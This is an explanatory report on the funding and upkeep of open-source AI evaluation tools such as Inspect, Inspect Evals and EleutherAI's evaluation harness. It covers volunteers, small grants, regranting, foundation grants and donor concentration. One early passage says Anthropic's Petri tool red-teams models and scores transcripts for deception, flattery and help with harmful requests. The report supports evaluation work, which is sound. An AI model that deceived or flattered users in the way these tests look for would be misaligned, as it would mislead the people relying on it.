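# How open-source AI safety and evaluation tools are funded and governed

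## What these tools are and what it costs to keep them working

Open-source AI safety and evaluation tools are programs for testing AI models, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some test for abilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and others for bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user. Researchers, governments and AI companies run these tools, often on the same models. "Open source" means that the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, so nobody has to pay for a copy. Maintaining the code still takes skilled labour and computing time, which someone other than the ordinary user usually has to pay for.

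### The kinds of tool

An evaluation framework runs tests on a model and scores the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, develops a framework called *Inspect* with the nonprofit Meridian Labs. An Inspect test has three parts. The dataset holds the tasks and their correct answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, either with a single request or by letting the model work through many steps with tools such as a command line. The scorer marks the answer by matching text or having a model grade it.

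A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers often publish benchmark code that nobody maintains afterwards, so some projects collect benchmarks and rewrite them to run on a common framework. Inspect Evals does this for the Inspect framework, and held more than 120 evaluations by May 2026, according to its *About the Register*.

Tools for automated auditing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) probe a model in simulated situations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one called Petri in October 2025. Its "auditor" model acts out scenarios with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests.

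Interpretability libraries, such as TransformerLens, let researchers read and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a family of models called Pythia for interpretability research. Public leaderboards show results for many models on one page. LMArena, for example, ranks models by users' votes.

### How an open-source project runs

Inspect uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify, distribute, sell and sub-license the code, as TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* explained. A company can therefore build a commercial product on Inspect without paying its developers.

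The code and its history sit in a repository, usually on the website GitHub. Anybody can copy the repository, but only maintainers, who are responsible for keeping the project working, can change the original. Other contributors edit a copy and submit their changes as a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and then either merges into the original or rejects.

Even a small repair takes several steps under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*. The contributor opens an issue (a public note describing the fault), writes the fix, adds automated tests and runs the evaluation on a few samples. If the fix could change scores, the contributor also raises the evaluation's version number so that nobody compares old results with new ones by accident. A language model reviews the submission first, followed by human reviewers. Contributors may use AI agents to write the code if a person reviews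 and tests it before submission. In the lm-evaluation-harness, EleutherAI's evaluation framework, newcomers must also accept a contributor licence agreement, which covers the project's rights in their code.

Outside help therefore creates work before it saves any. By November 2026, Inspect Evals was accepting pull requests only from pre-approved contributors and asking everyone else to report faults and upload logs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

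### Writing a tool once and maintaining it for years

Volunteers write much of the code. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe groups of five to ten engineers who spend five weeks moving benchmarks from papers into Inspect Evals under one project manager. Once the code is written, maintenance costs recur for as long as anyone uses it.

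Maintainers need to answer every pull request and bug report. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a September 2025 funding request from the nonprofit then managing the collection, sets out the cost of maintenance unusually clearly. The team aimed to reply to pull requests within three days, but calculated that it had only about two thirds of the engineering hours needed to meet its response targets 80% of the time. A £53,000 government contract paid for 1.2 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person working full time) from September to November. The full plan needed £90,000, for about 3.0 FTE. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000, or about £4,000 for each of the 90-odd evaluations then in the collection. At the contract's lower rate, a year would still cost more than £200,000. These estimates rest on the applicant's own figures, which cover management and improvements as well as repairs.

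Changes in other software cause much of the repair work. Inspect Evals 0.30.0 depends directly on 15 other packages, and each changes on its own schedule. When a package from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, moved to version 4.0.0, some evaluations stopped working. Arcadia Impact also warned of evaluations that "start working differently, without being noticed", which is worse than a visible failure because the scores still look normal.

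Maintainers can freeze every package at a known version to keep results stable, but two evaluations may then require different versions of the same package, which prevents them from being installed together. Partly for this reason, and partly because thorough quality checks on every submission took too much effort, Inspect Evals stopped accepting new evaluation code on 8 May 2026. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and register a short file that points to it. The central team has less to maintain because each author now maintains their own evaluation.

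New models add maintenance work. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, and any of them can change the interface that outside programs use to send requests. The version number rose by 47 between the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released on 20 May, and its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, which is roughly one step every three days. New features account for some of that increase.

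Computing time is another cost, because checking a benchmark means paying for a model's answers. Contributors to Inspect Evals compare their results with published ones and investigate deviations of more than 5%. Where a full run costs too much, they test a random subset, up to $100 or 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss rare but important cases. The expense recurs because maintainers must repeat the manual tests whenever an implementation changes.

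Models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single run can mislead. To find out how many repeats a benchmark needs, the team puts 100 questions to a model ten times each and looks for the number of repeats *K* at which

E[σᵢ²] / *K* ≪ Var(x̄).

The left side is the average run-to-run noise on a single question, divided by the number of repeats. The right side is the spread between questions. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, more repeats make little difference. The procedure uses 1,000 answers before the real measurement begins.

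Security also takes ongoing work, because these tools run code written by AI models. Inspect confines that code to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and supports at least five sandboxing systems, all of which need upkeep. Contributions from strangers are another risk, so Inspect Evals uses an AI model to screen new entries to its register. A security finding blocks an entry until its author fixes the problem or a maintainer waives the block.

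### Why the users do not simply pay

Software is a nonrival good, meaning that one person's use does not reduce the amount available to others. As Takhteyev noted at UC Berkeley, copyright normally lets a producer exclude people who do not pay. A producer who chooses an open-source licence gives up that power.

Suppose *n* users each gain *v* a year from upkeep that costs *c* a year. The upkeep is worth paying for if *nv* > *c*, but a user acting alone will pay for it only if *v* > *c*. When *v* is between *c*/*n* and *c*, no user will pay for the upkeep alone, even though the users as a group would be better off with it.

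Suppose forty organisations use a tool, each gains £10,000 a year from its upkeep, and the upkeep costs £200,000 a year. The total benefit is £400,000, twice the cost, but no organisation will spend £200,000 to gain £10,000. If they split the bill, each would pay £5,000 and come out £5,000 ahead. But an organisation that pays nothing while the others cover the bill comes out £10,000 ahead, so all forty have an incentive not to pay.

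If one of the forty is a large user that gains £250,000 from the upkeep, it can pay the whole £200,000 and still be £50,000 better off, while the other 39 get the upkeep free. But a further £60,000 of work might be worth £40,000 to the large user and £2,000 to each of the others. The combined benefit would be £118,000, nearly double the cost, yet the large user would have no reason to pay for it. Arcadia Impact's shortfall in 2025 looked something like this, in that AISI paid for part of the work and advised the team to find other funders for the rest. Arcadia Impact itself attributed the shortfall to AISI's budget and a new tax requirement.

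Large users sometimes support these tools with labour. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code back, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One reason to contribute is to avoid maintaining a fork, a separate version that an organisation with special needs can keep but must reconcile with each new release. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey with 567 responses, in which organisations kept an average of 86 private forks, each requiring about 60 hours of labour per release cycle. The total rises steeply with size, from 147 hours per cycle in organisations with fewer than 250 employees to 11,152 in those with more than 5,000. This fits the model, in which a user pays alone only if its *v* is big enough. Respondents also put the benefits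 of contributing at 2.5 times the costs, but this figure deserves less weight because it rests on their own estimates and the Linux Foundation has an interest in more companies contributing.

Using a shared framework also has drawbacks. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists slower delivery of the features Apollo wanted and possibly weeks of work to move its existing tests across. The organisation, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, took three months to decide and chose Inspect anyway.

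### How large the gap between cost and use may be

The best-known attempt to measure the gap for open-source software in general is a Harvard Business School working paper, "The Value of Open Source Software" (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. An earlier post by Wladawsky-Berger, *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), describes the method. The economists used records of the open-source packages inside software at tens of thousands of firms, along with scans of nearly nine million websites. They used the lines of code in each package to estimate how many hours it would take to rewrite, and priced those hours with global wage data. They estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost about $4.2 billion (range $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion). If every firm had to rewrite each package it used, the cost would be $8.8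 trillion (range $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion), about 2,100 times as much. About 3,000 programmers had produced over 93% of the value on the first measure.

Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objected to the $8.8 trillion estimate because companies would not each rewrite everything if open source vanished. Instead, he argued, some firm would write a package once and sell it to the others, a case that an appendix to the working paper values at $177 million. He therefore rejected the paper's most quoted claim, that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source, because it comes from adding the $8.8 trillion to actual spending of $3.4 trillion. But the $177 million he prefers is far below the paper's own estimate for writing the code once, so it can hardly be a full account of what users gain.

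The plainer finding, that a modest amount of labour serves an enormous number of firms, holds up. Neither total includes the cost of upkeep, *c* in the model. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) notes that counting lines of code leaves out maintenance and non-technical labour.

### Why evaluation tools are a special case

Unlike a web server, an evaluation tool produces scores that make one company's model look safer or more capable than another's, and the same companies may be paying for the tool. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports the tool's results for recent frontier models. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, saying that the tool should be independent of any AI lab if people are to regard its results as neutral.

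A funder can bias a tool without being dishonest. The wording of a prompt and the software around a model both affect its score, and the best choice differs from model to model. The maintainers of Inspect Evals decided not to tune either to each model, for consistency, and Abbas and colleagues concede that this may favour some models. Someone also has to decide which benchmark to add next and which bug to fix first.

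How results are presented also matters. Suppose, with invented scores, that model A gets 71% of 500 questions right and model B gets 69%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to +8 points. The interval includes zero, so the test has not shown which model is better, but a leaderboard that prints only averages still puts A first. Comparing the two models question by question usually narrows the interval, but it requires keeping and analysing the individual answers.

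Mistakes in shared evaluations can also spread widely. Arcadia Impact quotes an AISI researcher as saying that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, based its version of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill, on the one in Inspect Evals. An error in the Inspect Evals version could therefore have ended up in two governments' tests.

Benchmarks also become less useful after publication, because their tasks and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well from memory. Under the public-good model, one party's use leaves the tool as good as before for everyone else, but this is true of an open benchmark only for a while. Replacing outdated tests is therefore another recurring cost.

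A single project may need several funders to cover all this. AISI funded the development and maintenance of Inspect Evals, while Open Philanthropy, a foundation, supported the coordination of its volunteers. Some funding covers only a very short period. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a contributor who had finished one month of funded work asked donors to fund the next. The main funders differ in what they expect in return.

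| Source | Who pays | What the payer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, donors and small grants | Contributors, with their time; individuals and small funds, with cash | Experience, credit or a fix they need themselves |
| Foundations | Philanthropic funds | Progress on the fund's mission, often through a named project |
| Governments | Public agencies, through staff, contracts and research grants | Tools that serve official testing, or the research a grant describes |
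| AI developers | Companies that build models, with cash, computing credits, model access or code | Tests they can run on their own models, and credibility with outsiders |
| Paid versions | Customers who buy hosting or added features | A reliable service and support |
| Projects that become companies | Investors | A financial return |

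## Volunteers, individual donors and small grants

Open-source AI tools often start with volunteers working in their spare time. EleutherAI, the research institute behind the LM Evaluation Harness, began this way, and its members worked almost entirely in public. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as a server on the chat service Discord. They wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced but made available only to selected outsiders.

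### Donated labour and donated computers

EleutherAI had no formal membership. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) explains that a member with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone. If others took an interest, the member recruited volunteers from the server and asked for a share of the group's computing time. Nearly all discussion took place in public channels, so newcomers could read a project's whole history before offering to help. Phang and colleagues saw people with little background in computer science become core contributors or lead projects within weeks.

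Companies donated the computing time. Leahy already had free use of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, through the TPU Research Cloud. In January 2021 the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would provide the chips to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. No money changed hands, but according to EleutherAI (2021), the group would in return thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

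These conditions were a small burden, since EleutherAI had already planned to meet all of them except the acknowledgement. But the group now depended on CoreWeave for chips, and a worldwide shortage delayed the project. EleutherAI released the resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. It had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, but was still the largest openly available language model at the time.

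The LM Evaluation Harness grew out of the same effort, because the group needed a way to compare its models with others. Its members found that small choices in scoring could change the results greatly. On MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, the usual method checks how likely the model is to produce the letter of the right answer. According to a later history by EleutherAI, when the group checked the full text of the answer instead, scores rose by about as much as they would from making a model 25 times larger. The harness's maintainers have to make such choices and keep them consistent, and the chips provided by Google and CoreWeave did not fund their time.

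### Why unpaid work stopped being enough

Keeping volunteers proved harder than attracting them. Phang and colleagues report that initially keen members often drifted away, or delivered work late or not at all. Leahy and others concluded that you can't really get people to do boring things without paying them. This is a particular problem for evaluation tools, because much of their upkeep is work like repairing dataset links and answering bug reports.

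Stella Biderman, another leading member, came to a similar view. EleutherAI was teaching people skills that could earn them hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for nothing. Many of them left in 2022:

| Who left | Where they went | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy and Sid Black | Founded Conjecture, which works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) | 18 full-time staff within its first year |
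| Louis Castricato | Founded CarperAI, a lab that trains models on human preferences | 13 full-time staff, more than 40 volunteers and two open-source libraries |
| Tanishq Abraham | Founded MedARC, which applies AI to medicine | A separate research group |
| Most of the text-to-image researchers | Joined Stability AI, a company that builds image generators | Work that stayed open source but moved off the server |
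| Leo Gao and Ben Wang | Joined OpenAI | Gao still took part in alignment discussions |

From April to July 2022, EleutherAI's server was so quiet that some members wondered whether the group was over. People wanted to be where the research was happening, so each departure gave others a reason to leave. Because its alignment researchers were now at Conjecture and OpenAI, the group could do little safety research outside interpretability.

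The wider field probably gained from these moves, since CarperAI released its libraries and Stability AI supported its new employees in publishing their work openly. But EleutherAI lost the people who understood its projects best. One of those projects, the Tuned Lens, is a method for reading what a model is about to predict from its intermediate layers. It stalled when one of its developers left to start a company and the others were busy. Anyone could have continued it, but nobody was responsible for doing so, and work resumed only when Nora Belrose, a newer member, took it over.

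### From a server to an institute

Biderman had offers from companies that build language models but spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn EleutherAI into a nonprofit research institute. She restarted projects on the public server and helped core contributors find money to work on them part-time. Stability AI, which had hired away many of the image researchers, provided much of the support for this recovery.

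EleutherAI incorporated its institute in early 2023. In the announcement, it called doing cutting-edge research alongside a forty-hour job "unsustainable for most contributors". The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the backers as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and one individual, Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Most of the founding money therefore came from companies with a commercial interest in AI.

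EleutherAI said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. This does not necessarily mean that it employed all of them, although press reports said the new institute made their full-time work possible. Biderman told The NonProfit Times that a legal organisation could keep full-time employees and plan longer projects than a volunteer group could. Shivanshu Purohit, its chief engineer, said that becoming a nonprofit also allowed EleutherAI to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

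The institute still had to compete for staff after it began paying them. By February 2025 it had an annual budget of less than $3 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were hiring its staff at three or four times their previous pay. The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network had joined Hugging Face and Stability AI as backers. Biderman had turned down an investor who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status.

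EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. In 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote of hundreds of volunteer researchers, so the two figures probably cover different groups. A public server attracts many people who help once or occasionally, but few who can be relied on every month.

### Who maintains the harness now

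Responsibility for the LM Evaluation Harness has changed hands several times. Gao was the first-named author of the 2021 release. Hailey Schoelkopf (2024) listed on a CV the role of co-lead maintainer and a research post at EleutherAI that began in September 2022. Schoelkopf no longer appears on EleutherAI's *Staff* page, which puts evaluation infrastructure under the natural-language team. Baber Abbasi, a member of that team, publishes new versions and does much of the central maintenance, according to release records.

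EleutherAI thus pays for at least part of the upkeep by employing Abbasi. His salary probably comes from the institute's overall budget or from grants for evaluation work, since there is little sign that anyone funds the harness directly. In September 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed no funding file for the repository. GitHub uses that file to display a project's donation links. Abbasi and Biderman also lead a project to write tutorials for the harness, listed on the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Harness and Tutorials* page. EleutherAI co-founded the coalition, which has its own grants.

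Version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf et al., 2026), published in May 2026, combined paid and unpaid work. It included 59 merged pull requests. Abbasi wrote 10 of them, and one of the release's 26 first-time contributors wrote 13.

Abbasi's share of the work was larger than his share of the pull requests. He rewrote the code that finds and loads benchmarks, repaired the automated tests and prepared the release. Outsiders mostly fixed faults they had come across or added something they wanted. One noticed that a function meant to calculate a median was returning an arbitrary number from the list, which could have kept producing plausible but wrong results for a long time.

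Volunteers also bring knowledge that a small staff is unlikely to have. Version 0.4.9 had 43 first-time contributors and added tests in Norwegian, Korean, Moroccan Arabic and many African languages, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*. EleutherAI could hardly employ a speaker of each language. In the next release, Abbasi kept the harness on versions of a Hugging Face package earlier than 4.0.0, the update that broke some of Inspect Evals. Such maintenance has to be done promptly, though almost nobody finds it interesting.

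Some contributors whom EleutherAI does not pay are paid by someone else. In the May 2026 release, one account name ends in "amd" and another in "IBM", and the author list describes one person as an open-source developer at IBM. One change from an IBM-labelled account fixed the harness's connection to IBM's own AI service. Such contributors have much more reason to maintain one part of the tool than to look after the rest.

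### Organising volunteers in cohorts

Inspect Evals ran five-week cohorts of five to ten volunteer engineers, who learned to build evaluations and contributed new benchmarks to the collection.

The team chose the benchmarks it wanted before each cohort started, so volunteers knew what the maintainers would accept. It rated each candidate for difficulty and favoured those that filled gaps in the collection, came from credible sources and were still hard for the best models. Outside the cohorts, the team posted the benchmarks it most wanted as public GitHub issues and supported anyone who took one on.

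Abbas and colleagues write that the five weeks began with a week of introduction. Each volunteer then wrote a plan setting out what the benchmark measured, how it scored answers and how to check that the new version worked. The cohort's project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before any coding began. A mistake in the scoring method is much easier to correct in a two-page plan than in finished code.

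Volunteers next wrote the code as a draft pull request, which the manager and a fellow volunteer reviewed again. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's benchmarks on part of the data. The final submission included a report of the results. Automated tests then checked the code, and reviewers read logs to make sure that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool in the test can cause an agent to fail regardless of its ability.

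The collection had more than 70 evaluations eight months after its publication. Abbas and colleagues do not give separate figures for the cohorts, so readers cannot work out how many benchmarks a typical group finished or how many volunteers dropped out. They concluded that the cohorts had increased the number of contributions while maintaining quality. This is plausible, but it is the organisers' own assessment and they had no comparison group.

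### What free labour costs

Supervision is the obvious expense. Arcadia Impact's government contract in 2025 came to about £14,700 per full-time month of work. At that rate, a manager who spent five full weeks on a cohort would cost about £17,000, or £3,400 per volunteer for a group of five and £1,700 for a group of ten. A part-time manager would cost less, but reviews by other maintainers would add to the total.

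If a paid engineer took two weeks to move one benchmark into the collection, the work would cost about £6,800 at the same rate. Paying an engineer to move two benchmarks would cost less than the manager's time, and paying for three would cost more, so a cohort would need to finish at least three to save money. A group of ten should manage that easily, and a group of five should too unless most of its members drop out. On these assumptions, the cohorts were a cheap way to produce code.

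The upkeep is harder to justify. At Arcadia Impact's average of about £4,000 a year per evaluation, ten volunteers who each added one evaluation would raise the annual cost by less than £40,000, because some costs do not depend on the number of evaluations. But the increase would recur every year after the volunteers had gone. Open Philanthropy's support for the cohorts therefore paid for work that increased the AI Security Institute's maintenance bill.

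A maintainer should compare a contribution's value with the work of reviewing and maintaining it, even when the code is free. AI coding assistants make the trade-off worse because they reduce the effort of writing a submission far more than the effort of checking one.

### One small grant in numbers

Some volunteers try to turn their work into a job by asking donors for a month or two of salary at a time. Anthony Duong, a software engineer, sought money for full-time work on Inspect through Manifund, a website where donors fund posted proposals. He already helped maintain three open-source interpretability tools. He wanted about $15,000 a month, to replace as much of his industry salary as possible.

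Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave Duong $10,000, explaining that Duong had done great work on the interpretability tools and that they had discussed his plans. After the first month went well, Hobbhahn gave another $10,000 to cover the next one while Duong looked for longer-term support. Duong had planned to work for two months but worked for seven, the last five unpaid, and then asked for a third $10,000.

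He received $20,000 for the two funded months, 67% of his $30,000 target. Over all seven months, the same $20,000 was 19% of his $105,000 target and averaged about $2,860 a month, so his own savings or other income covered most of the cost of his work.

In that time the maintainers merged 56 of his pull requests. Half were for Inspect, 25 for Inspect Evals and three for related tools. His additions included support for a Google model that operates a computer and a way to edit scores after a test. He also wrote a separate package for running tests in sandboxes on Modal, a cloud service. Meridian Labs based part of its sandbox software on that package.

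At $20,000, the 56 pull requests cost $357 each. At his full target rate, they would have cost $1,875 each. The code is the same in both cases, so the lower figure mostly reflects how long he was willing to work without pay.

Even if all the pull requests were paid work, their number would be a poor guide to their value. Abbasi's rewrite of the harness's loading system counts as one pull request, the same as a correction to a single dataset address. Duong's total leaves out the package that Meridian Labs built on, documentation, and the bugs he investigated but didn't fix himself. It also leaves out the time Inspect's maintainers spent reviewing his work. A funder who rewarded the number of pull requests would encourage contributors to split their changes up, which would give maintainers more to review.

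A better test would be which features people used and whether the maintainers would otherwise have had to write them. The strongest evidence on that point is that Meridian Labs, which knows the software well, chose to build on his code. Hobbhahn was also well placed to judge, since Apollo Research had adopted Inspect for its own tests.

### How regranting works

Regranting lets many people make quick decisions like Hobbhahn's. A donor gives money to a fund, which divides some of it among regrantors, usually people who know a field well, and each regrantor decides how to spend their share. The fund normally checks that a grant is legal and fits its charitable purpose before paying the recipient, but it does not send the proposal to a committee. Manifund has run regranting programmes alongside its public fundraising pages.

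Regranting is fast because the regrantor often knows the applicant. Speed matters most for small grants, because a careful review can cost a large fraction of the amount granted. Suppose three committee members each spend five hours on an application, and their time is worth $100 an hour. The review costs $1,500, which is 15% of a $10,000 grant but 0.3% of a $500,000 grant. A regrantor who knows the applicant's work and needs an hour to decide would use $100 of time, or 1% of the $10,000 grant. Funding only a month of work also limits the loss if the regrantor is wrong, and the results of that month help with the next decision, as they did when Hobbhahn paid Duong a second time.

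Regrantors can only fund people they hear about. A committee with an open application form might find a good engineer whom a regrantor would miss because nobody in the field knows them. A regrantor may also favour tools that their own organisation uses. That can lead to well-informed choices, but it leaves less popular tools without a funder.

Regrantors rarely support anyone for long, mainly because their budgets are small compared with a salary. An engineer who costs $15,000 a month would use up a $100,000 budget in less than seven months, leaving nothing for anybody else. The budget also usually lasts for a fixed period, after which the fund has to raise more money and may choose different regrantors. It therefore makes sense for a regrantor to pay for a trial and hope that a larger funder will take over.

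Larger funders take longer to decide and may have different priorities. While they decide, the recipient has to work unpaid or find another job. Duong carried on for five months, but someone with less savings or a family to support might not have been able to. If he had left after the second month, Inspect would have lost a contributor just as he had become familiar with the code, even though his only funder was pleased with his work.

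## Foundations and pooled philanthropic funds

A foundation can pay a whole team for several years, while a regrantor like Hobbhahn usually pays one person for a month or two. Coefficient Giving is among the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety work. It supported EleutherAI and the Inspect Evals volunteers under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

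### From first contact to renewal

Most grants start when the funder approaches the recipient. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its staff usually find potential recipients themselves and discuss the idea with senior colleagues before asking for details.

Open calls give people whom a funder's staff don't know a chance to win grants. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research, with a budget of about $40 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to send a research plan, a timeline and a budget, and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving them.

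During the review, an investigator asks what the work would achieve, what might go wrong and how the applicant would use a larger or smaller sum. The review typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Senior staff then decide within a week or two.

Coefficient Giving generally recommends the grant to a partner, such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks and sends the money. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved have gone through. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits and for individuals, 40 days for nonprofits elsewhere, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities abroad. Including a typical investigation, a US nonprofit would therefore wait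 about two to four months for its money.

Coefficient Giving's grants do not cover expenses from before their start date, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. An institution that paid a maintainer through a five-month search for funding, like the one Duong supported himself through, could not recover those wages from the new grant. To receive a grant, an organisation also needs a legal form and a bank account in its own name. A project with neither can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers money on the project's behalf.

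Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports unless the law requires them, which is often the case for grants to individuals and foreign organisations. The grant investigator usually calls the grantee or sends a form every six months to ask about progress and problems. Open Philanthropy has described these conversations as central to its renewal decisions.

As a grant's end date approaches, the funder investigates again, with more attention to what the recipient has achieved. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, which describes a different fund from the one for AI, says that one-off project grants are usually not renewable. If the fund decides against renewing an eligible grant, it often pays for one more year at the same level, but it doesn't guarantee this.

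### Which grants can pay for maintenance

A recipient can spend general support on anything within its mission, including a maintainer's salary. A restricted grant pays only for a named project, which in this field is often a new benchmark. A restricted grant can pay for maintenance if the proposal includes it, but only until the grant ends.

A team that receives a two-year restricted grant and publishes its benchmark after 20 months has four months left to fix faults. If a change to another package breaks the benchmark in month 30, the grant will not cover the repair. Under Coefficient Giving's rules, the team must return any restricted money it has neither spent nor committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension. An extension allows more time to spend what is left but adds no money.

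Restricted grants also contribute a little to an organisation's shared costs (overhead, or indirect costs). Coefficient Giving limits this to 10% of a project's direct costs at universities and typically 15% elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a smaller funder, allows at most 10% (*Research Grants 2025*, 2025). To pay a maintainer $150,000 a year from a 15% overhead, an organisation would need projects with direct costs of $1 million a year, and would have no overhead left for rent or accounting. At 10%, it would need $1.5 million.

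Open Philanthropy has argued for general support on the grounds that recipients usually know their work better than the funder does. It preferred to find people who shared its goals and let them settle the details. When funding work within a large organisation, it might still restrict the grant so that the people it meant to support controlled the money. Such a restriction could help a maintainer at a university by preventing the department from spending the money on something else.

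When a grant is for general support, the recipient's managers decide how much goes to maintenance. They may choose to fund a new study that will attract attention and further grants instead of another year of fixing bugs.

### Epoch AI's donor list

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and developed a difficult mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath, is unusually open about its donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more from June 2022 to October 2026. The stated amounts add up as follows:

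| Donor | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| All stated amounts | $50,056,707 | 100% |

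One grant of $22,732,096 in October 2026 accounts for 45% of the total. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 91.9%.

The list leaves out smaller gifts and gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences, which funded a pilot of a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems in December 2025. Coefficient Giving's share would fall below 90% only if other donors had given another $3.1 million, which is more than all their stated donations combined. The 96% figure covers only donations. Epoch also earns money from contracts with AI companies, governments and investment firms, but the page doesn't give the amount.

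The dates are less reliable than the total. Epoch dates a grant of $4,132,488 to April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) gives an award date of February 2025 and a two-year term. Estimates of Epoch's funding by year will therefore differ depending on which page is used.

About 92% of Coefficient Giving's money to Epoch came as general support. Epoch lists a specific purpose for three of the other grants: $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for FrontierMath. It lists none for a $188,558 grant in February 2023, which Open Philanthropy recorded as being for "worldview investigations" related to AI. Epoch therefore has considerable freedom to pay for maintenance, even though almost all the money comes from one funder.

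### The case for and against one large funder

If Coefficient Giving stopped supporting Epoch, the other donors would have to give about 22 times as much as they have so far to match its support. New donors might be hard to find. Coefficient Giving said in a funding call, reproduced by the funding-opportunities website Granted AI, that the other philanthropists it advised each gave "far less" to the issue than it did.

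The risk extends beyond one organisation, because Coefficient Giving has also funded EleutherAI, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI and the volunteers at Inspect Evals. A change in its priorities could leave several of them short of money at once. If one then abandoned a tool, the others would struggle to take it over for its users.

A dominant funder also influences what researchers choose to measure. In its 2025 call for safety research, Open Philanthropy marked its favourite topics, set a high bar for others, and described the selection as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Such bias is hard to avoid because reviewers are best at judging what they know. The bias matters less when researchers can take a topic that one funder dislikes to another funder of similar size.

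Personal connections are another difficulty in a small field. The person leading Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks was married to the founder of the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationship in the call, which used METR's tasks as an example of eligible work. Disclosure lets outsiders judge the connection, but applicants still lack a comparable alternative funder.

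However, a large funder saves an organisation a lot of fundraising. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Epoch $195,000 in May 2026. Epoch would need about 117 grants of that size to replace the one it received in October. If each application took 20 hours of Epoch's time, as a typical Coefficient Giving investigation does, they would take more than 2,300 hours in total, over a year's work for one person. The grants would also have different end dates and conditions. A large general-support grant lets an organisation hire permanent staff, who are more necessary for maintenance than for most research.

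This stability lasts only until the grant ends, so an organisation with one main funder needs reserves. Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains from these would give it more money when its work matters most. The stocks would be less useful if they fell just as donors lost interest in AI, and they give Epoch a financial stake in the industry it studies.

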